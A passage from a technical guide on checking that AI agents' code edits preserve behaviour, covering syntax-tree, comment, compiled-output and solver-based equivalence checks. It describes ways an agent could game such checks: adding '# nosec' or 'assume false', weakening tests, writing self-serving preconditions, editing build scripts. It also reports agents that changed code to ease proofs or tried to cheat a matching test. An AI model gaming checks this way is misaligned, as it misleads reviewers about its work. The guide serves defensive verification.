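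People who ask an agent to "add comments" to Python code often want docstrings as well. The check can allow this by removing docstrings from both trees before comparing them, but a pass then means only that the two versions match apart from their docstrings. Someone still has to find out whether the program uses its docstrings at runtime.

Tree comparison can also reject harmless edits to strings. Some programmers document a variable by placing a string on the line after it. Goodger and van Rossum note that Python's compiler ignores such strings. Each one still has a node in the tree, though, so the check rejects an edit to it.

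### Black's safety check

Black, a widely used formatter, rewrites the layout of Python files in a fixed style. It can change most of the lines in a file, so its developers built in a tree comparison. After formatting a file, Black parses the original and the output, and it does not save the output if the trees differ. If either version fails to parse, Black stops with an error. Black's *The uncompromising code formatter* calls the check "a safety measure which slows down processing".

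Black's documentation lists three differences that the check deliberately tolerates:

- **Whitespace in docstrings.** Black re-indents docstrings and trims spaces at their ends. The developers argue that every practical use of docstrings they know of cleans up this whitespace anyway.
- **Parentheses after `del`.** `del (a, b)` and `del a, b` have different trees but do the same thing.
- **Type comments.** Programmers can state a variable's type in a comment, such as `# type: int`. Black has Python include these comments in the tree, but formatting may move them. They have no effect on the running program.

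The exceptions for `del` and type comments follow from the rules of Python. The docstring exception relies on the developers' knowledge of how people use docstrings, and it covers more than indentation. Black's *parsing.py* splits text into lines with a Python function that treats a form feed, an old page-break character, as a line ending. It then joins the lines with ordinary line breaks, so the comparison can't distinguish a form feed from a line break. According to Black's *Change Log*, the formatter turned form feeds in docstrings into line breaks until version 26.10.0, released in October 2026.

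A more serious false accept involved f-strings, which are Python strings that can contain expressions in braces. Since Python 3.12, an expression inside an f-string can use the same quotation marks as the string around it:

```python
print(f"{"|".join(['a', 'b', 'c'])}")
```

This prints `a|b|c`. The parser that Black uses for formatting didn't support the new syntax, and it took the line for two separate strings with the operator `|` between them. Black puts spaces around operators, so it produced this:

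```python
print(f"{" | ".join(['a', 'b', 'c'])}")
```

The program now printed `a | b | c`. A user reported the error in the Black issue *AST safety check fails to catch incorrect f-string change*.

The safety check uses Python's own parser, which correctly parsed the constant as `'|'` in one version and `' | '` in the other. But before comparing them, the check removed spaces from both ends of every line in every string, a step the developers had meant for docstrings. This turned both constants into `'|'`, so the damaged code passed.

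JelleZijlstra's *Fix AST safety check false negative* limited the tolerance to docstrings, and Black released the fix in version 24.3.0. Black then stopped with an error on such f-strings until version 24.4.1 added support for them. Version 24.4.0 fixed some false rejects, described as "unwanted crashes", that the check had caused.

The same tolerance would be far more dangerous in a check on agents, because an agent can make any edit. The old comparison would have accepted a change from `line.split(" ")` to `line.split("")`, even though the second version always raises an error. A check for "comments only" needs none of Black's three exceptions.

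### Faults in the trusted base

A tree comparison is only as reliable as its parser. In September 2024, Black was failing at random on some files under Python 3.12.5. hauntsaninja (2024), in *Regression in 3.12.5 causing non-deterministic failures in Black*, reproduced the problem without Black. A short script parsed the same text over and over until it got two different trees. The text contained this f-string:

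```python
f"{argparse.OPTIONAL[:9]=}"
```

The equals sign makes Python print the text of the expression before its value. On some Macs, the characters `:9]=` were often missing from that text, probably because Python's tokenizer read memory before initializing it.

The reported failures were false rejects, in which Black found a difference that its formatting hadn't caused. In principle, the fault could also cause a false accept if the only change was in characters that the parser lost from both versions. Black 24.10.0 refuses to run on Python 3.12.5. In the discussion of *Prevent use on Python 3.12.5* (hauntsaninja, 2024), the maintainers also considered declaring the two incompatible in Black's package information, but decided against it because Python's installer would have picked an older version of Black that lacked the declaration.

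The parser must also support the version of Python the program is written for. For example, a check that runs on Python 3.11 can't parse the nested quotation marks above.

A check's settings are also part of its trusted base. Black's GitHub Action, which runs the formatter automatically on GitHub, can read the version of Black to install from the project's configuration file. Until a security fix in version 26.10.1, the file could contain a web address instead of a version number, so anyone able to edit it, including an agent, could have replaced Black with another program.

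### Proof annotations

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The verifier often needs annotations, such as loop invariants, which are conditions that must hold before and after each pass through a loop. These annotations have no effect on the compiled program. Language models can write them, but a model usually returns the whole program and may change the code to make the proof easier.

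*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which the original program sets `b := a+1` before a loop. The model changed the assignment to `b := a` and added the invariant `a <= b <= n`. In the original program, that invariant fails at the start of the loop if `a` equals `n`, because `b` is then `n+1`, so a correct proof needs a more careful invariant. The model's change made the simple invariant work, but the loop now started one element too early.

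DafnyPro's checker uses Dafny's parser to strip the annotations from the model's output, then requires the rest to be identical to the original program. If it isn't, the model must try again, up to a limit of ten attempts per program. The verifier runs only on outputs that pass this check.

With DafnyPro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced correct proofs for 86% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, 16 percentage points more than with the verifier's feedback alone. Most of this gain came from parts of the system other than the checker. Proof hints added 9.97 points, and removing unnecessary invariants added 3.19. The checker helped indirectly, because Banerjee and colleagues used its parser to repair 70 programs that didn't compile. The benchmark's creators had removed the original annotations with an improvised tool that sometimes deleted only part of an invariant. The repairs added 3.58 points for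 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.96 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

They didn't separately measure the effect of rejecting altered programs. If anything, rejection should lower a model's score, because some altered programs would otherwise count as successes.

A checker of this kind must also restrict which annotations a model may add. Dafny's `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, and `assume false` makes it accept any claim. Adding this line would leave the program's code unchanged but make the proof meaningless.

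### Comments that have effects

Some comments are also instructions to a tool. Parsers usually discard all comments, so a plain tree comparison can accept a comment edit that changes what the program does.

| Comment | Read by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `# frozen_string_literal: true` | Ruby | Prevents changes to strings written in the file |
| `//go:build linux` | Go's build tools | Leaves the file out of builds for other systems |
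| `//go:embed prices.json` | Go's compiler | Copies a file's contents into the variable below |
| `# -*- coding: latin-1 -*-` | Python | Sets how Python decodes the file |
| `/*#__PURE__*/` | JavaScript bundlers | Allows removal of the next function call if nothing uses its result |
| `/** @ORM\Column(type="integer") */` | Older versions of PHP's Doctrine library | Links a field to a database column |
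| `/*+ MAX_EXECUTION_TIME(1000) */` | MySQL | Stops a query after one second |
| `# nosec` | Bandit, a security scanner | Hides warnings about the line |

**Compilers and interpreters.** Ruby's *Code Comments* calls such instructions "magic comments". The one in the table makes code raise an error if it appends text to a string literal in that file. The comment must be in the file's first comment section, so moving it below a line of code disables it.

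In Go, adding a space to the instruction `//go:embed` turns it into an ordinary comment, `// go:embed`, so an agent that tidies the spacing can leave a variable empty. Go programs can also include C code in a comment directly above `import "C"`, and if an agent adds an explanation there, Go will try to compile it as C. These comments are exceptions to the description of `safechange`, which gives a change in comments as an example of a safe edit.

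Python looks for an encoding comment only in the first two lines of a file. Adding two lines of comments at the top pushes an existing one to line 3, where it has no effect. Python also recognizes these comments loosely, so the comment `# Encoding: see the manual` on line 1 stops the program from running because Python searches for an encoding called "see". `same_tree` catches both problems because it gives the parser the raw bytes of the file. If it decoded the file first, Python would ignore the encoding comment and the check could miss the error. Black's check has this weakness. Black 26.10.1 also fixed a bug in which the formatter could move an encoding comment into the first two lines.

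On Linux and macOS, the operating system also reads the first line of a script. If the line begins with `#!`, it names the program that should run the script. Adding a comment above that line can break the script, even though the Python syntax tree stays the same.

Bundlers combine a website's JavaScript files and remove code that the site doesn't need. Suppose a function call sets up the payment page, but the program doesn't use its return value. If an agent adds the comment `/*#__PURE__*/` before the call, the bundler may delete the call from the published site. Tests that run the unbundled source files will still pass.

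Some programs can read their own comments while running. PHP gives programs access to their documentation comments, and some libraries use them for settings. PHP recognizes these comments by their opening `/**`, so deleting one asterisk disables them. JavaScript programs can also read comments inside a function, because converting the function to text returns its full source code.

**Databases.** Comments beginning with `/*+` are instructions for how a database should carry out a query. Most affect only speed, but the one in the table makes a slow query fail. MySQL also runs the text between `/*!` and `*/` as part of the query. If the query is inside a string in a Python program, the tree comparison will detect any change to its comments, because the whole string is a constant. If the query is in a separate file, the check must either require that file to stay unchanged or be able to interpret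 MySQL's comments.

Comments such as `# noqa`, `# type: ignore` and `# nosec` hide warnings from style checkers, type checkers and security scanners. They don't change the program's behavior, but they weaken the other checks in a merge gate. An agent told to make every check pass could add one and truthfully report that it had changed only comments. Deleting a comment can also turn off a test. Go runs an example function as a test only if it ends with a comment giving the expected output. Without that comment, Go compiles the example but doesn't run it.

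### Edits that only look like comments

Other edits look like comments in a diff but change the code itself. A real parser catches these. In C, a backslash at the end of a line joins it to the next line before the compiler looks for comments:

```c
// Price lists are in C:\shop\
s = s - discount;
```

If an agent adds the first line, the second becomes part of the comment and the program no longer applies the discount. The diff shows only one new comment, but the subtraction is missing from the new tree.

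Java has a similar trap. It converts codes such as `\u000a`, which stands for a line break, before it looks for comments. In the line `// Done. \u000a total = 0;`, `total = 0;` is therefore code that runs. Even an ordinary comment such as `// Saved in C:\users` can stop the program from compiling, because four hexadecimal digits must follow `\u`.

Removing comments with a simple text search instead of a parser can hide code changes. Deleting everything after `#` would make `"page#top"` and `"page#end"` identical, so the check would miss a changed link.

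C's preprocessor removes code that doesn't apply to the current system before the parser runs, so comparing syntax trees on Linux will usually miss a change to a Windows-only section. Comparing the files' tokens before preprocessing avoids this, because the files contain the sections for every system.

### Text that other agents read

Text that no compiler reads can still affect a program if a coding agent later acts on it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* reports that in runs where Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated file, it removed a median of 198 lines from 9 existing files. In one run, the agent replaced a type called `Column` with plain text constants, and the project's original tests could no longer find it.

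Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the outdated file. An edit to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md can therefore influence future code even though the program never uses either file. Step 2 of the check rejects such an edit because it allows changes only to source code it can parse.

Comments in source code probably influence agents less than instruction files do. The study attributes the problem to instruction files reaching the model as instructions. Source code arrives as tool output, which models learn to give less weight. The experiments didn't test misleading comments, though, and a false one could still cause harm when the agent has no other guidance. For example, adding `# discount is a percentage` to `total` doesn't change the tree, but the next agent to edit the function might divide the discount by 100.

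### A stronger check

To close most of these gaps, a check needs rules for comments as well as for the tree. For an agent with instructions to add comments to Python code, it could add these rules to the procedure above:

- After removal of the new comments, the new file must have the same tokens as the old one, with all the old comments still in place. This stops an agent from deleting or moving an existing instruction, and also from adding parentheses or changing quotation marks.
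- No new comment may match a known instruction such as `noqa`, `nosec` or `type:`. The search must ignore capitalization, because the style checker Flake8 also accepts `# NOQA`.
- No new comment may appear in the first two lines or directly beside an existing instruction. Some instructions apply only to the next line, so a comment in between would disable them.
- Docstrings must stay the same unless the request allows changes to them. If it does, the check should list the changed docstrings separately for a person to review.

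Python's `tokenize` module lists a file's tokens, including comments, so the first rule needs little code. The tree comparison is still useful as a second check because it uses the same parser that Python will use when it runs the program.

Parsing typically takes milliseconds per file. Maintenance is the larger burden, since every language needs its own parser and its own list of instructions. The rules also reject some harmless edits, such as removing a `# noqa` that the code no longer needs.

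No public list can cover every comment that matters, because a company's own scripts may read comments to generate code or documentation. Before relying on the check, a team has to search its build scripts and libraries for anything that reads source files. The check must also run from a copy the agent can't edit. Even then, added comments shift the line numbers in error reports and in some compiled files, and a program that reads its own source code can still behave differently. A tool that can only insert comments would prevent the agent from changing other text, but it would still need rules about which comments are safe.

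## Comparing compiled output

A tree comparison rejects the renaming of `s` to `subtotal`, but a processor never sees the names of local variables. In a language like C, Go or Rust, the compiler assigns each local variable a register or a place in memory and drops the name. A check that compares what the compiler produces can therefore accept some refactorings that a tree comparison can't:

1. Build the old version.
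2. Build the new version with the same compiler and settings, at the same directory path, because compilers often write paths into their output.
3. Remove whatever would differ anyway, such as dates, version strings and debug information (tables that link instructions to source lines and variable names).
4. Compare the rest byte by byte, and reject the change at any difference.

Here is a small C function:

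```c
int net(int price, int discount) {
    int s = price - discount;
    return s;
}
```

With optimization on, the GCC compiler typically turns its body into three instructions for a PC processor, which take up five bytes:

```
89 f8    mov eax, edi    copy the price
29 f0    sub eax, esi    subtract the discount
c3       ret             return the result
```

Renaming `s` gives the same five bytes, as does removing it and writing `return price - discount;`. With optimization off, GCC stores `s` in memory before returning it, so removing the variable changes the machine code, but renaming it still doesn't. The compiler settings affect which refactorings the check can accept.

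### The Linux kernel's objdiff

Jason Cooper was adding two cryptographic drivers, Skein and Threefish, to the Linux kernel's staging area, which holds code that doesn't yet meet the project's standards. Some of the cleanup commits changed over 90% of the lines. *scripts: objdiff: detect object code changes between two commits* (Cooper, 2014) presented a script to confirm that such commits hadn't accidentally changed the object code.

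After building each of two consecutive commits, the developer has `objdiff` record the object files, which are the compiled forms of the individual source files. For each object file, the script runs a disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, and deletes the address at the start of each line. Otherwise, one extra instruction would shift every later address, and unchanged instructions would show up as differences. The script then compares the two listings and returns the same exit codes as the `diff` command, so developers can run it automatically on every commit in a series.

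The first version of objdiff could fail on a commit that only added comments. A kernel build can include debug information and a "bug table", which records the source line of each internal check, and both change when line numbers move. Boyd (2017), in *scripts: objdiff: Ignore debug info when comparing*, made the script discard both and warned that there might be "other things to drop later". Every exclusion can hide a real change, as Black's tolerance for spaces did. For example, the bug table also records whether a warning should appear every time or only once, so discarding the table can hide a change to that setting.

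A more serious gap in Cooper's script is that it can miss a change in which function is called. In an object file for a PC, a call to a function in another file contains a blank address, and a separate entry called a relocation gives the function's name. The script's disassembler command doesn't print relocations. If an agent replaces `mutex_lock(&m)`, which reserves some shared data, with `mutex_unlock(&m)`, which releases it, the listings from before and after the edit can be identical. Adding the disassembler's `-r` option would print the relocations and expose the change.

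### The program itself or the files it produces

Cooper's script compares the compiled form of the edited code. When the edited program is itself a compiler, developers can also compare what the old and new compilers produce from the same source files. Even a harmless cleanup may change the compiler's own binary, but it shouldn't change the compiler's output.

Go's developers compare compiled output with a tool called `toolstash`. A developer saves a working copy of the compiler, edits its source, installs the new version and then builds Go's standard library through `toolstash -cmp`. For each package, the tool runs both compilers and checks that their object files are identical. The Ladybird browser project has compared two compilers' output in a similar way.

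Go's development tools write the time and identifier of the latest commit into every object file, so two equivalent compilers built from different commits would never produce identical object files. `toolstash` ignores this version string, according to the documentation in Debian's *main.go*. After a mismatch, it finds the first point where the instructions differ. It also compiles the code again with optimization off to check whether the difference appears only when the optimizer runs.

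LLVM's BOLT, which rearranges the machine code of finished programs to make them faster, has been tested by comparing both its own compiled binaries and the programs they produce. Its "NFC mode" starts with a script, LLVM's *nfc check setup*, that builds `llvm-bolt.old` from the previous commit and `llvm-bolt.new` from the current one. *[BOLT] Check llvm-bolt binaries before running NFC checks* (Amir Ayupov, 2022) made the build server skip the remaining checks if the two files were identical. If they differed, a second script ran both versions on the same test inputs and compared the programs they produced.

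| Check | Edited program | What the check compares | Inputs that a match covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `objdiff` | Linux kernel | The kernel's own instructions | All |
| BOLT, first step | BOLT | BOLT's own binary | All |
| `toolstash -cmp` | Go compiler | Object files from both compilers | Only the source files compiled |
| BOLT, second step | BOLT | Programs written by both versions | Only the test inputs |

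In the last two rows, a match is only a test result and doesn't prove that behavior is unchanged. A new Go compiler could reproduce the compiled output for the entire standard library and still mistranslate a program that uses some feature in an unusual way.

In July 2025, LLVM reported that BOLT's build server no longer used the second script. The server now compares the two binaries only to decide whether to run BOLT's ordinary tests. A patch that edits only the tests leaves the binary unchanged, so this comparison alone would skip the changed tests. *[BOLT] Create marker for source changes in nfc-mode testing* (Mpeis, 2025) added an option that also looks for changed files in BOLT's source folder. A merge gate that compares only binaries has the same gap, and an agent could exploit it by weakening a test, since that doesn't alter the program.

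Comparison scripts can also have bugs. Ayupov (2025), in *[BOLT][test] Fix NFC mismatches in perf2bolt tests*, traced a series of false alarms to the way a comparison script replaced calls to a related tool, `perf2bolt`.

### What a match proves

If an edit leaves a program's own binary unchanged, the program will behave as before on every input in the same environment. This holds even if the compiler has bugs, because users get the same machine code either way. This conclusion depends on several conditions.

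**The build must include the edited code.** A kernel build for one type of processor leaves out code for the others, along with any drivers that the settings turn off. Any edit to that code will pass unless the check also builds configurations that include it. Scripts, tests and settings files that no compiler reads need a separate rule, such as a ban on changing them.

**Builds must be deterministic,** meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. Embedded dates, random identifiers and parallel steps that finish in varying order can prevent this. Building the old version twice is a simple test for this. If the two results differ, the check will reject harmless edits until someone removes the cause.

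An agent that can edit the build script could have it copy the old program instead of compiling the new source. Leftover object files from an earlier build can have the same effect by accident. The merge gate should therefore run both builds from scratch, with a compiler and build script that the agent can't change.

**The program must not read its source while running,** or load templates or other data files that the edit has changed.

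A match is also a fact about one build, and the two versions of the source may still differ in meaning. Suppose an agent simplifies an addition in C:

```diff
-    return (int)((unsigned)a + (unsigned)b);
+    return a + b;
```

GCC usually compiles both lines to the same instruction. But if the sum is too large for an `int`, the old line wraps around to a negative number, while the new one has undefined behavior, so a later version of the compiler could remove a check that depends on the result. The match was correct for the build the team compared, but the edit made the code more likely to break in later builds.

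### Why a mismatch proves little

Some edits that change only comments also change the machine code:

```diff
+    // An empty order is allowed.
     assert(n >= 0);
```

Adding a one-line comment above an `assert` changes the compiled output because it raises the line number of the `assert` by one. The program prints that number if the `assert` fails, so the compiler stores it among the program's instructions, and stripping debug information doesn't remove it. Comparing tokens or syntax trees is a better way to check that an edit changed only comments.

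Optimizers add many more false rejects. For example, a compiler often copies a short function's instructions into each place that calls it, depending partly on the function's estimated size. If an agent moves three lines into a helper function, the compiler may copy them back and produce the same binary as before. Otherwise, the binary changes although the behavior doesn't. Accordingly, *[BOLT] Fold bolt-nfc builder into BOLTBuilder* (Amir Ayupov, 2022) treated a mismatch as information and set BOLT's build server not to fail when the comparison did.

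A mismatch can still show a reviewer where to look. *livepatch/klp-build* (Poimboeuf, 2025) introduced a tool for making live patches, which fix a running kernel. The tool builds the kernel before and after a patch with the same options, computes a checksum for every function and lists the functions that changed. An option proposed in the same series finds the first differing instruction in each one. If an agent has supposedly tidied one function but the list contains twelve, a reviewer can start with the other eleven.

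The main drawback is having to compile everything twice. Developers can reduce the work by building only the part they need, as BOLT's script does when it builds `llvm-bolt` and not the rest of LLVM. In a series of commits, each build can also serve as the "old" version for the next comparison, so ten commits need eleven builds instead of twenty.

### Interpreted languages

Python compiles each function to a code object before running it, so a checker can compare code objects instead of machine code. A code object holds simple instructions for the interpreter, along with constants, names and line numbers. The instructions refer to local variables by position. In `total`, `s` is at position 2, after `prices` (0) and `discount` (1), so renaming `s` changes a list of names but none of the instructions.

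Python's own `==` for code objects is too strict for this purpose, because it also compares line numbers and the names of local variables. A check has to compare the other fields itself:

- the instructions, flags and exception tables
- the names of functions, global variables and attributes
- the number, kinds and names of the parameters, since callers may use `discount=5`
- the constants, including their types, so that `0` and `0.0` don't match
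- the code objects of any functions defined inside, which Python stores among the constants

Docstrings are also among the constants. Python leaves them out when it compiles with its highest optimization setting, but this setting also removes every `assert`, so the check would miss a deleted `assert`.

Python's compiler optimizes much less than GCC, so removing a temporary variable changes the compiled instructions. Comparing compiled Python therefore accepts fewer refactorings than comparing optimized C. Relying on a match also assumes that the Python version and imported modules are the same, and that no code reads the names of local variables, as `locals()` does. For JavaScript, a team can compare the output of a minifier, which removes comments and shortens local names.

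### Agents rebuilding games to match the original

In 2026, agents began using this kind of check on a large scale. Hobbyists who want the source code of an old game sometimes attempt a "matching decompilation", in which they write new source until the original compiler and settings produce exactly the same bytes as the published game. These projects often use a comparison tool called objdiff, which is unrelated to the kernel script of the same name.

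Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years, according to the administrator of the hobbyist site decomp.dev, quoted in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026). The site announced in October 2026 that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the agents' success partly to comparing compiled output, which lets them work for hours without a person grading the results. It also credits volunteers, because the agents were often just finishing work that volunteers had been doing for five or six years.

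*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) shows how much difference the check makes. It describes using agents to rebuild a first-person shooter in C++. For the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it, with no automatic comparison. They covered about 80% of the game, which started up and loaded maps. The code was easy to read but wrong. The agents had invented some logic, removed other parts and replaced quick memory reads with far slower table lookups. The reviewing agent had accepted many of these changes because comments in the code justified them.

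Heumann then added an automatic test of whether each function matched the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009 and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the test. After three months, the rebuilt source contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched byte for byte. The functions that don't match aren't necessarily wrong, since equivalent source can compile differently. Heumann estimated that the project had used 600 to 700 billion tokens and cost about €1,200 with subscriptions.

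Source code can compile to matching bytes and still be hard to understand. For example, an agent could paste the original machine code into a C++ file as raw instructions, which would match perfectly but be no easier to read. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Willison (2025) quotes Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games and expects a good match to also look like code that a developer of the time might have written. Similarly, when a team asks an agent to make its own code more readable, a binary comparison can confirm that the program is unchanged but not that the source has improved.

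## Proving that two versions are equivalent

Comparing compiled output doesn't help when a refactoring changes the instructions. Suppose an agent edits a function that finds the midpoint of two whole numbers:

```diff
-    return (a + b) / 2;
+    return a + (b - a) / 2;
```

Programmers often make this change because `a + b` can be too large for a 32-bit number. The two formulas are equal in ordinary algebra, but they normally compile to different instructions, so a binary comparison rejects the edit. Trying every input is also impractical, because two 32-bit numbers have about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second.

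An equivalence checker covers all of these inputs at once by reasoning about formulas:

1. Translate each version into a formula for its result, using the same unknowns `a` and `b`.
2. Ask a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, for an `a` and `b` that give different results.
3. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running both versions. If it reports that none exist, the versions are equivalent for the modelled language and range of inputs. If it runs out of time, the question stays open.

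With Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft, the midpoint example takes a few lines of Python:

```python
from z3 import *

a, b = BitVecs("a b", 32)      # any two 32-bit numbers
old = (a + b) / 2
new = a + (b - a) / 2

solve(old != new)              # finds a difference
solve(old != new, 0 <= a, a <= b,
      BVAddNoOverflow(a, b, True))   # "no solution"
```

Z3 treats each number as 32 unknown bits and turns the arithmetic into a large circuit of simple logical operations. When a partial choice of bits leads to a contradiction, Z3 rules out every input that contains it, so it doesn't have to try inputs one by one. Multiplication and division need much bigger circuits than addition and are a common reason solvers run out of time.

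In this model, as in Java, sums that are too large wrap around to negative numbers and division drops the fraction, rounding toward zero. The first query has many solutions, including these:

| Inputs | Old result | New result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = -3, b = 0 | -1 | -2 | -3/2 rounds up to -1, but 3/2 rounds down to 1, and -3 + 1 = -2 |
| a = 3, b = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3/2 rounds down to 1, but -3/2 rounds up to -1, and 3 - 1 = 2 |
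| a = b = 2147483647 | -1 | 2147483647 | The sum wraps around to -2 |

The second query adds three conditions: neither number is negative, `a` is no larger than `b`, and the sum doesn't overflow. Under these conditions, the two versions always give the same result. If we write `b` as `a + d`, the old version computes half of `2a + d`, which is `a` plus half of `d`. Since neither `a` nor `d` is negative, both versions round that half down.

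Whether the two formulas agree depends on the language. Python integers never overflow and `//` always rounds down, so the formulas agree for all integers if they use `//`. In C, where overflow is undefined, a refinement check ignores inputs on which the old version overflowed, so proving the edit correct requires only the assumption that 0 ≤ a ≤ b. Proving the reverse edit correct also requires the overflow condition.

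### Who supplies the precondition

The three conditions form a precondition, an assumption about inputs that the solver accepts without proof. In the midpoint example, the solver's verdict depends on this precondition. If the function belongs to a binary search, `a` and `b` are positions in an array, and the conditions hold as long as the array has no more than about a billion items. If another part of the program uses the same function to average two temperatures, the conditions can fail because temperatures can be negative.

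A checker that leaves out a necessary precondition raises false alarms. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* reports that VERT, a tool for checking translations from C to Rust, found differences in 120 correct translations when it was run on 519 small programs. In 65 of these cases, VERT had called the function with invalid inputs, such as an array with the wrong length.

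A precondition that is too strong is more dangerous than one that is too weak. If an agent writes the precondition for its own edit, it can exclude exactly the inputs on which the edit fails. A contradictory precondition, such as `a < b` and `b < a`, excludes every input, so any two programs pass. Alive2, a checker for LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), checks for preconditions that are always false before it compares programs. This check doesn't catch a precondition that some inputs satisfy but that excludes the ones on which the edit fails.

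For an agent's edit, the precondition should therefore come from somewhere other than the agent, or the checker should prove that every caller satisfies it. A runtime assertion at the start of the function is a weaker option. It stops the program on bad inputs, which may itself change the program's behavior.

### Loops and recursion

A formula has a fixed size, but a loop can run any number of times. The simplest solution is to unroll the loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. If a checker unrolls the loop in `total` three times, the proof covers only orders with up to three items. The checker can also use the solver to determine whether any permitted input makes the loop run more than three times. If none does, the proof covers every permitted input.

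A checker can cover any number of rounds by exploiting the similarity between the versions. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman called this approach regression verification. The old version takes the place of a specification, a formal description of what the program should do. Specifications are hard to write, even for experts. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) report in *VeriEquivBench* that 10% of the expert-written specifications in one collection were wrong and another 18% contained errors or ambiguities. Godlin and Strichman add in *Regression verification* that comparing two versions splits naturally into smaller problems. Strichman and Veitsman (2016) write in *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* that the difficulty depends on how much the versions differ in meaning, not on their size.

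A binary search that calls itself shows how the method works:

```c
int find(int *v, int lo, int hi, int x) {
    if (lo > hi) return -1;
    int m = (lo + hi) / 2;
    if (v[m] == x) return m;
    if (v[m] < x) return find(v, m + 1, hi, x);
    return find(v, lo, m - 1, x);
}
```

The new version differs only in computing `m` as `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`. The checker replaces the inner calls to `find` in both versions with calls to the same unknown function, `U`. The solver assumes only that `U` gives equal results for equal inputs. Neither version now contains recursion, so the solver can compare them directly. If it finds no difference, the original functions return the same result on every input for which both finish.

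The proof is by induction, showing that if the versions agree on the inner calls, they also agree on the outer one. In `find`, both versions compute the same `m` within the permitted range, so they pass the same values to `U`. The function's first line already ensures that `lo` is no larger than `hi`, so the precondition only has to require that `lo` isn't negative and that `hi` is at most 1,073,741,823. Godlin and Strichman's rule assumes only equal inputs, so a checker that adds a range must also prove that each inner call stays within it. The inner calls in `find` do, because `lo` never decreases and `hi` never increases.

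The Regression Verification Tool (RVT) applies this rule to whole programs. It turns every loop into a recursive function and starts with the functions that call no others. Once it has proved that the two versions of a function are equivalent, it replaces calls to either version with the same unknown function, so it never has to analyze them again.

The rule usually fails when the versions make different inner calls. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* gives two Fibonacci functions as an example. To compute the fourth number, one calls itself for the third and second, and the other for the second and first. The solver can't match the call for the third number, `U(3)`, with any call in the other version, so the proof fails although the functions are equivalent. The paper's method expands that call once, and then both versions make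 the same calls. Expanding calls doesn't help if one version adds up a list from the front and the other from the back.

### Solver-based tools in practice

Microsoft's SymDiff translates both versions into Boogie, a language designed for verification, and Boogie's verifier uses Z3 to prove pairs of procedures equivalent. Like RVT, it treats already matched procedures as unknown functions and produces a list of equivalent pairs. Strict equivalence rarely holds after a bug fix, so its developers also used it to check a weaker property, that the new version never fails on an input the old one handled safely. They proved this automatically for fixes to buffer overflows in excerpts of about 50 to 100 lines from programs such as Apache and Sendmail.

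*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) splits each refinement check into a series of smaller queries for Z3. These queries check, for example, whether the new function can trigger undefined behavior where the old one didn't, whether the return values match, and whether memory ends up in a permitted state.

Alive2 unrolls loops to a fixed bound and ignores any run that needs more iterations. This avoids false alarms, but Alive2 can accept a harmful change that shows only in later iterations. It also can't check infinite loops.

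Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own tests, which took around two and a half hours. It reported 121 violations, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail under such a tool. The researchers reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers. LLVM's ordinary tests had missed these bugs because those tests compare the optimized code with an expected text, which can itself be wrong.

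Results on whole programs were much less complete. The team compiled five programs, including the database SQLite, and compared functions before and after optimization. Each call to Z3 had a limit of one minute and one gigabyte of memory.

| Outcome | All five programs | SQLite alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 5,364 | 2,314 |
| Violation reported | 84 | 38 |
| Out of time | 5,472 | 2,102 |
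| Out of memory | 462 | 100 |
| Unsupported feature | 12,840 | 7,543 |

Alive2 proved only about 22% of the roughly 24,400 changed pairs. More than half used features it didn't yet support, such as function pointers and some library functions. These figures are from 2021 and concern changes made by a compiler. Developers can check their own edits by compiling both versions to IR and running Alive2's `alive-tv` command on the two files. The command compares one pair of functions at a time, so it suits a rewritten function better than code an agent has moved between several functions.

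Differential symbolic execution is another approach. It runs a program with unknowns instead of actual inputs, follows every branch, and records the condition and the result for each path. Suppose the agent makes the midpoint function safe for callers that pass the larger number first:

```java
if (a > b) return b + (a - b) / 2;
return a + (b - a) / 2;
```

This version has one path for `a > b` and another for `a ≤ b`. A solver compares the result on each path with the old `(a + b) / 2`. If neither number is negative and the sum doesn't overflow, both paths return the same result as the old expression, so the precondition no longer has to restrict the order of `a` and `b`.

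To save work, these tools can replace unchanged code with an unknown function, much as RVT does with matched calls. This can hide a fact that the proof depends on. For instance, if both versions contain the line `d = x * 0`, replacing it prevents the solver from deducing that `d` is zero. ARDiff, a tool for Java, starts with all unchanged code hidden and restores it piece by piece until a proof succeeds. PASDA starts with the full code and hides parts later.

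Glock, Pichler and Pinzger (2023), in *PASDA*, compared these tools on 141 pairs of Java programs. With a limit of one hour per pair, they got these results:

| Tool | Equivalent pairs proved (of 73) | Different pairs proved (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Original method (2008), reimplemented | 30 | 21 |
| ARDiff | 49 | 37 |
| PASDA | 51 | 53 |

None of the tools produced an incorrect proof. With a ten-second limit, ARDiff proved 45 pairs equivalent and PASDA 38, so most of the successful proofs were quick. When PASDA can't find a proof, it outputs a guess. After an hour it had labelled 27 pairs "maybe equivalent", but 8 of them were different, so a merge gate should reject edits with that label.

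The programs were also easy to check because they averaged 52.5 lines, handled only whole and decimal numbers, and used no arrays, strings or parallel execution. PASDA compares only return values and exceptions, so it would miss an added `print`.

### Proofs written by agents

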